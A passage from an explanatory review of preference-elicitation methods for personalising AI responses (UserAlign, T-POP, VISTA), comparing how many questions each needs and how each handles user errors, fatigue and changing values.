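| 0 | 19.1 | 99% | 49.3 | 95% |

Reaching a win rate of 85% took two questions for meals and about 34 for images. The image pools were twice as large and used 512 features instead of 64, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

A perfectly consistent user can find her favourite among 20 options in 19 comparisons, or among 40 in 39, by comparing the winner so far with each remaining option. With a threshold of zero, UserAlign saved no comparisons over this simple knockout for meals and needed more for images. It saves questions only if the user accepts a response that is good enough, rather than her favourite.

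Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people online. When participants followed their own tastes, UserAlign's choice of meal beat the default 86% of the time after ten comparisons, against 77% when the system picked the pairs at random. For images, the figures after 20 comparisons were 82% and 79%. With 120 sessions in each group, either difference could be due to chance. As with CAPE, asking some questions helped far more than selecting the best ones.

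UserAlign starts from scratch with each request. Sessions in the human study averaged about 7.5 minutes, roughly as long as Schwartz's full questionnaire takes. The woman would spend that time on one question about the job offer, and nothing the system learned about her would carry over when she asked how to talk to her father. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using a person's past choices to reduce the repetition.

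### Learning during ordinary use

A system can learn a user's preferences from the answers it gives anyway, without a separate question session. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to write two responses to each request. One follows the current estimate of the user's preferences, using reward-guided decoding. The other adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the responses provides new information. The system then retrains a small reward network on all the user's choices so far.

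In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users who wanted concise answers, an independent reward model scored the unmodified model's responses 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at its best. But Amulet, which steers decoding from a written preference, scored 0.67 without any choices. When people can state a preference in one word, asking them for it is quicker than learning it from their choices. T-POP would be more useful for priorities that people find hard to describe, but its main tests cover only creative, verbose, concise and uplifting styles.

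Choosing what to compare mattered more in T-POP than in CAPE. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64, against 0.51 when the second response was a random sample from the model. T-POP starts with an untrained reward network, so it can't use correlations from other users to interpret an uninformative choice. Selecting good comparisons may matter more when the prior is weak.

Learning this way also requires the user to read two responses to every request, one of which the system wrote partly as an experiment. That may be acceptable when she wants a recipe, but less so when she is deciding whether to leave a sick father.

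### Mistakes and tired users

UserAlign needs few questions because it assumes that users never make mistakes. If the woman misclicks, it permanently discards the weights that describe her correctly. If her answers eventually contradict one another and no weights remain, it stops and uses its best estimate, even though another question would be most useful at that point. A more cautious version allows for random errors. At a threshold of 1.0, it needed 181 questions for meals instead of 2.2, and for images it reached the 199-question limit with a win rate of only 59%.

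Bayesian updating offers a compromise. In the promotion example, the 80% and 20% figures already allow for untypical answers, so a contrary answer to an equally revealing question only cancels the first answer and permanently excludes nothing. Errors still make each answer less informative. An evenly split question yields 1 bit if the user never errs, 0.53 bits if she errs 10% of the time and 0.12 bits if she errs 30%.

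Qu and colleagues tested the effect of errors by reversing some of the simulated user's choices. When 30% were reversed, T-POP's score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. But reversing half the choices makes the feedback random, and the score was still 0.610, far above the 0.451 of an untrained reward network. Most of the improvement in this test therefore seems to come from something other than the user's choices, so the small drop at 30% is weak evidence that the method tolerates mistakes.

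Fatigue is also harder to handle than random errors. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people answer less carefully as a long survey goes on. If a user's error rate climbs from 10% to 30%, each evenly split question loses more than three-quarters of its value. A stopping rule based on a constant error rate will then allow too many questions and give the late answers too much weight. Someone who has started to pick whichever option comes first could end up with a false profile that is assigned high confidence.

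A developer could detect this by repeating an early question with the options in the opposite order. This uses one more question but provides some evidence of how much weight the system should give her recent answers.

Stopping after eight questions should reduce fatigue, but VISTA's results can't confirm this. The system selected from answers that people had already given while completing a long survey. No one took the short version, which would also put the questions in a different order and might get different answers.

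### When to ask again

Stopping rules usually assume that the user's values stay fixed. VISTA infers a profile once and reuses it, so the profile would be out of date if the woman's father recovered and her career now came first. T-POP keeps learning, but it counts every past choice equally. Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes to future work. UserAlign is the least affected, because it starts again with each request.

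A system with a saved profile could use information gain to decide when to check that the profile is still accurate. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the woman puts family first, and gradually lowers that estimate towards the population's 70% as her answers age. The expected information gain from another question like the one about the promotion then rises from 0.10 to 0.24 bits. With a threshold of 0.15 bits, the system would ask nothing at first and ask again once the estimate had fallen far enough. The developer still has to guess how quickly values change to set how fast the estimate falls.
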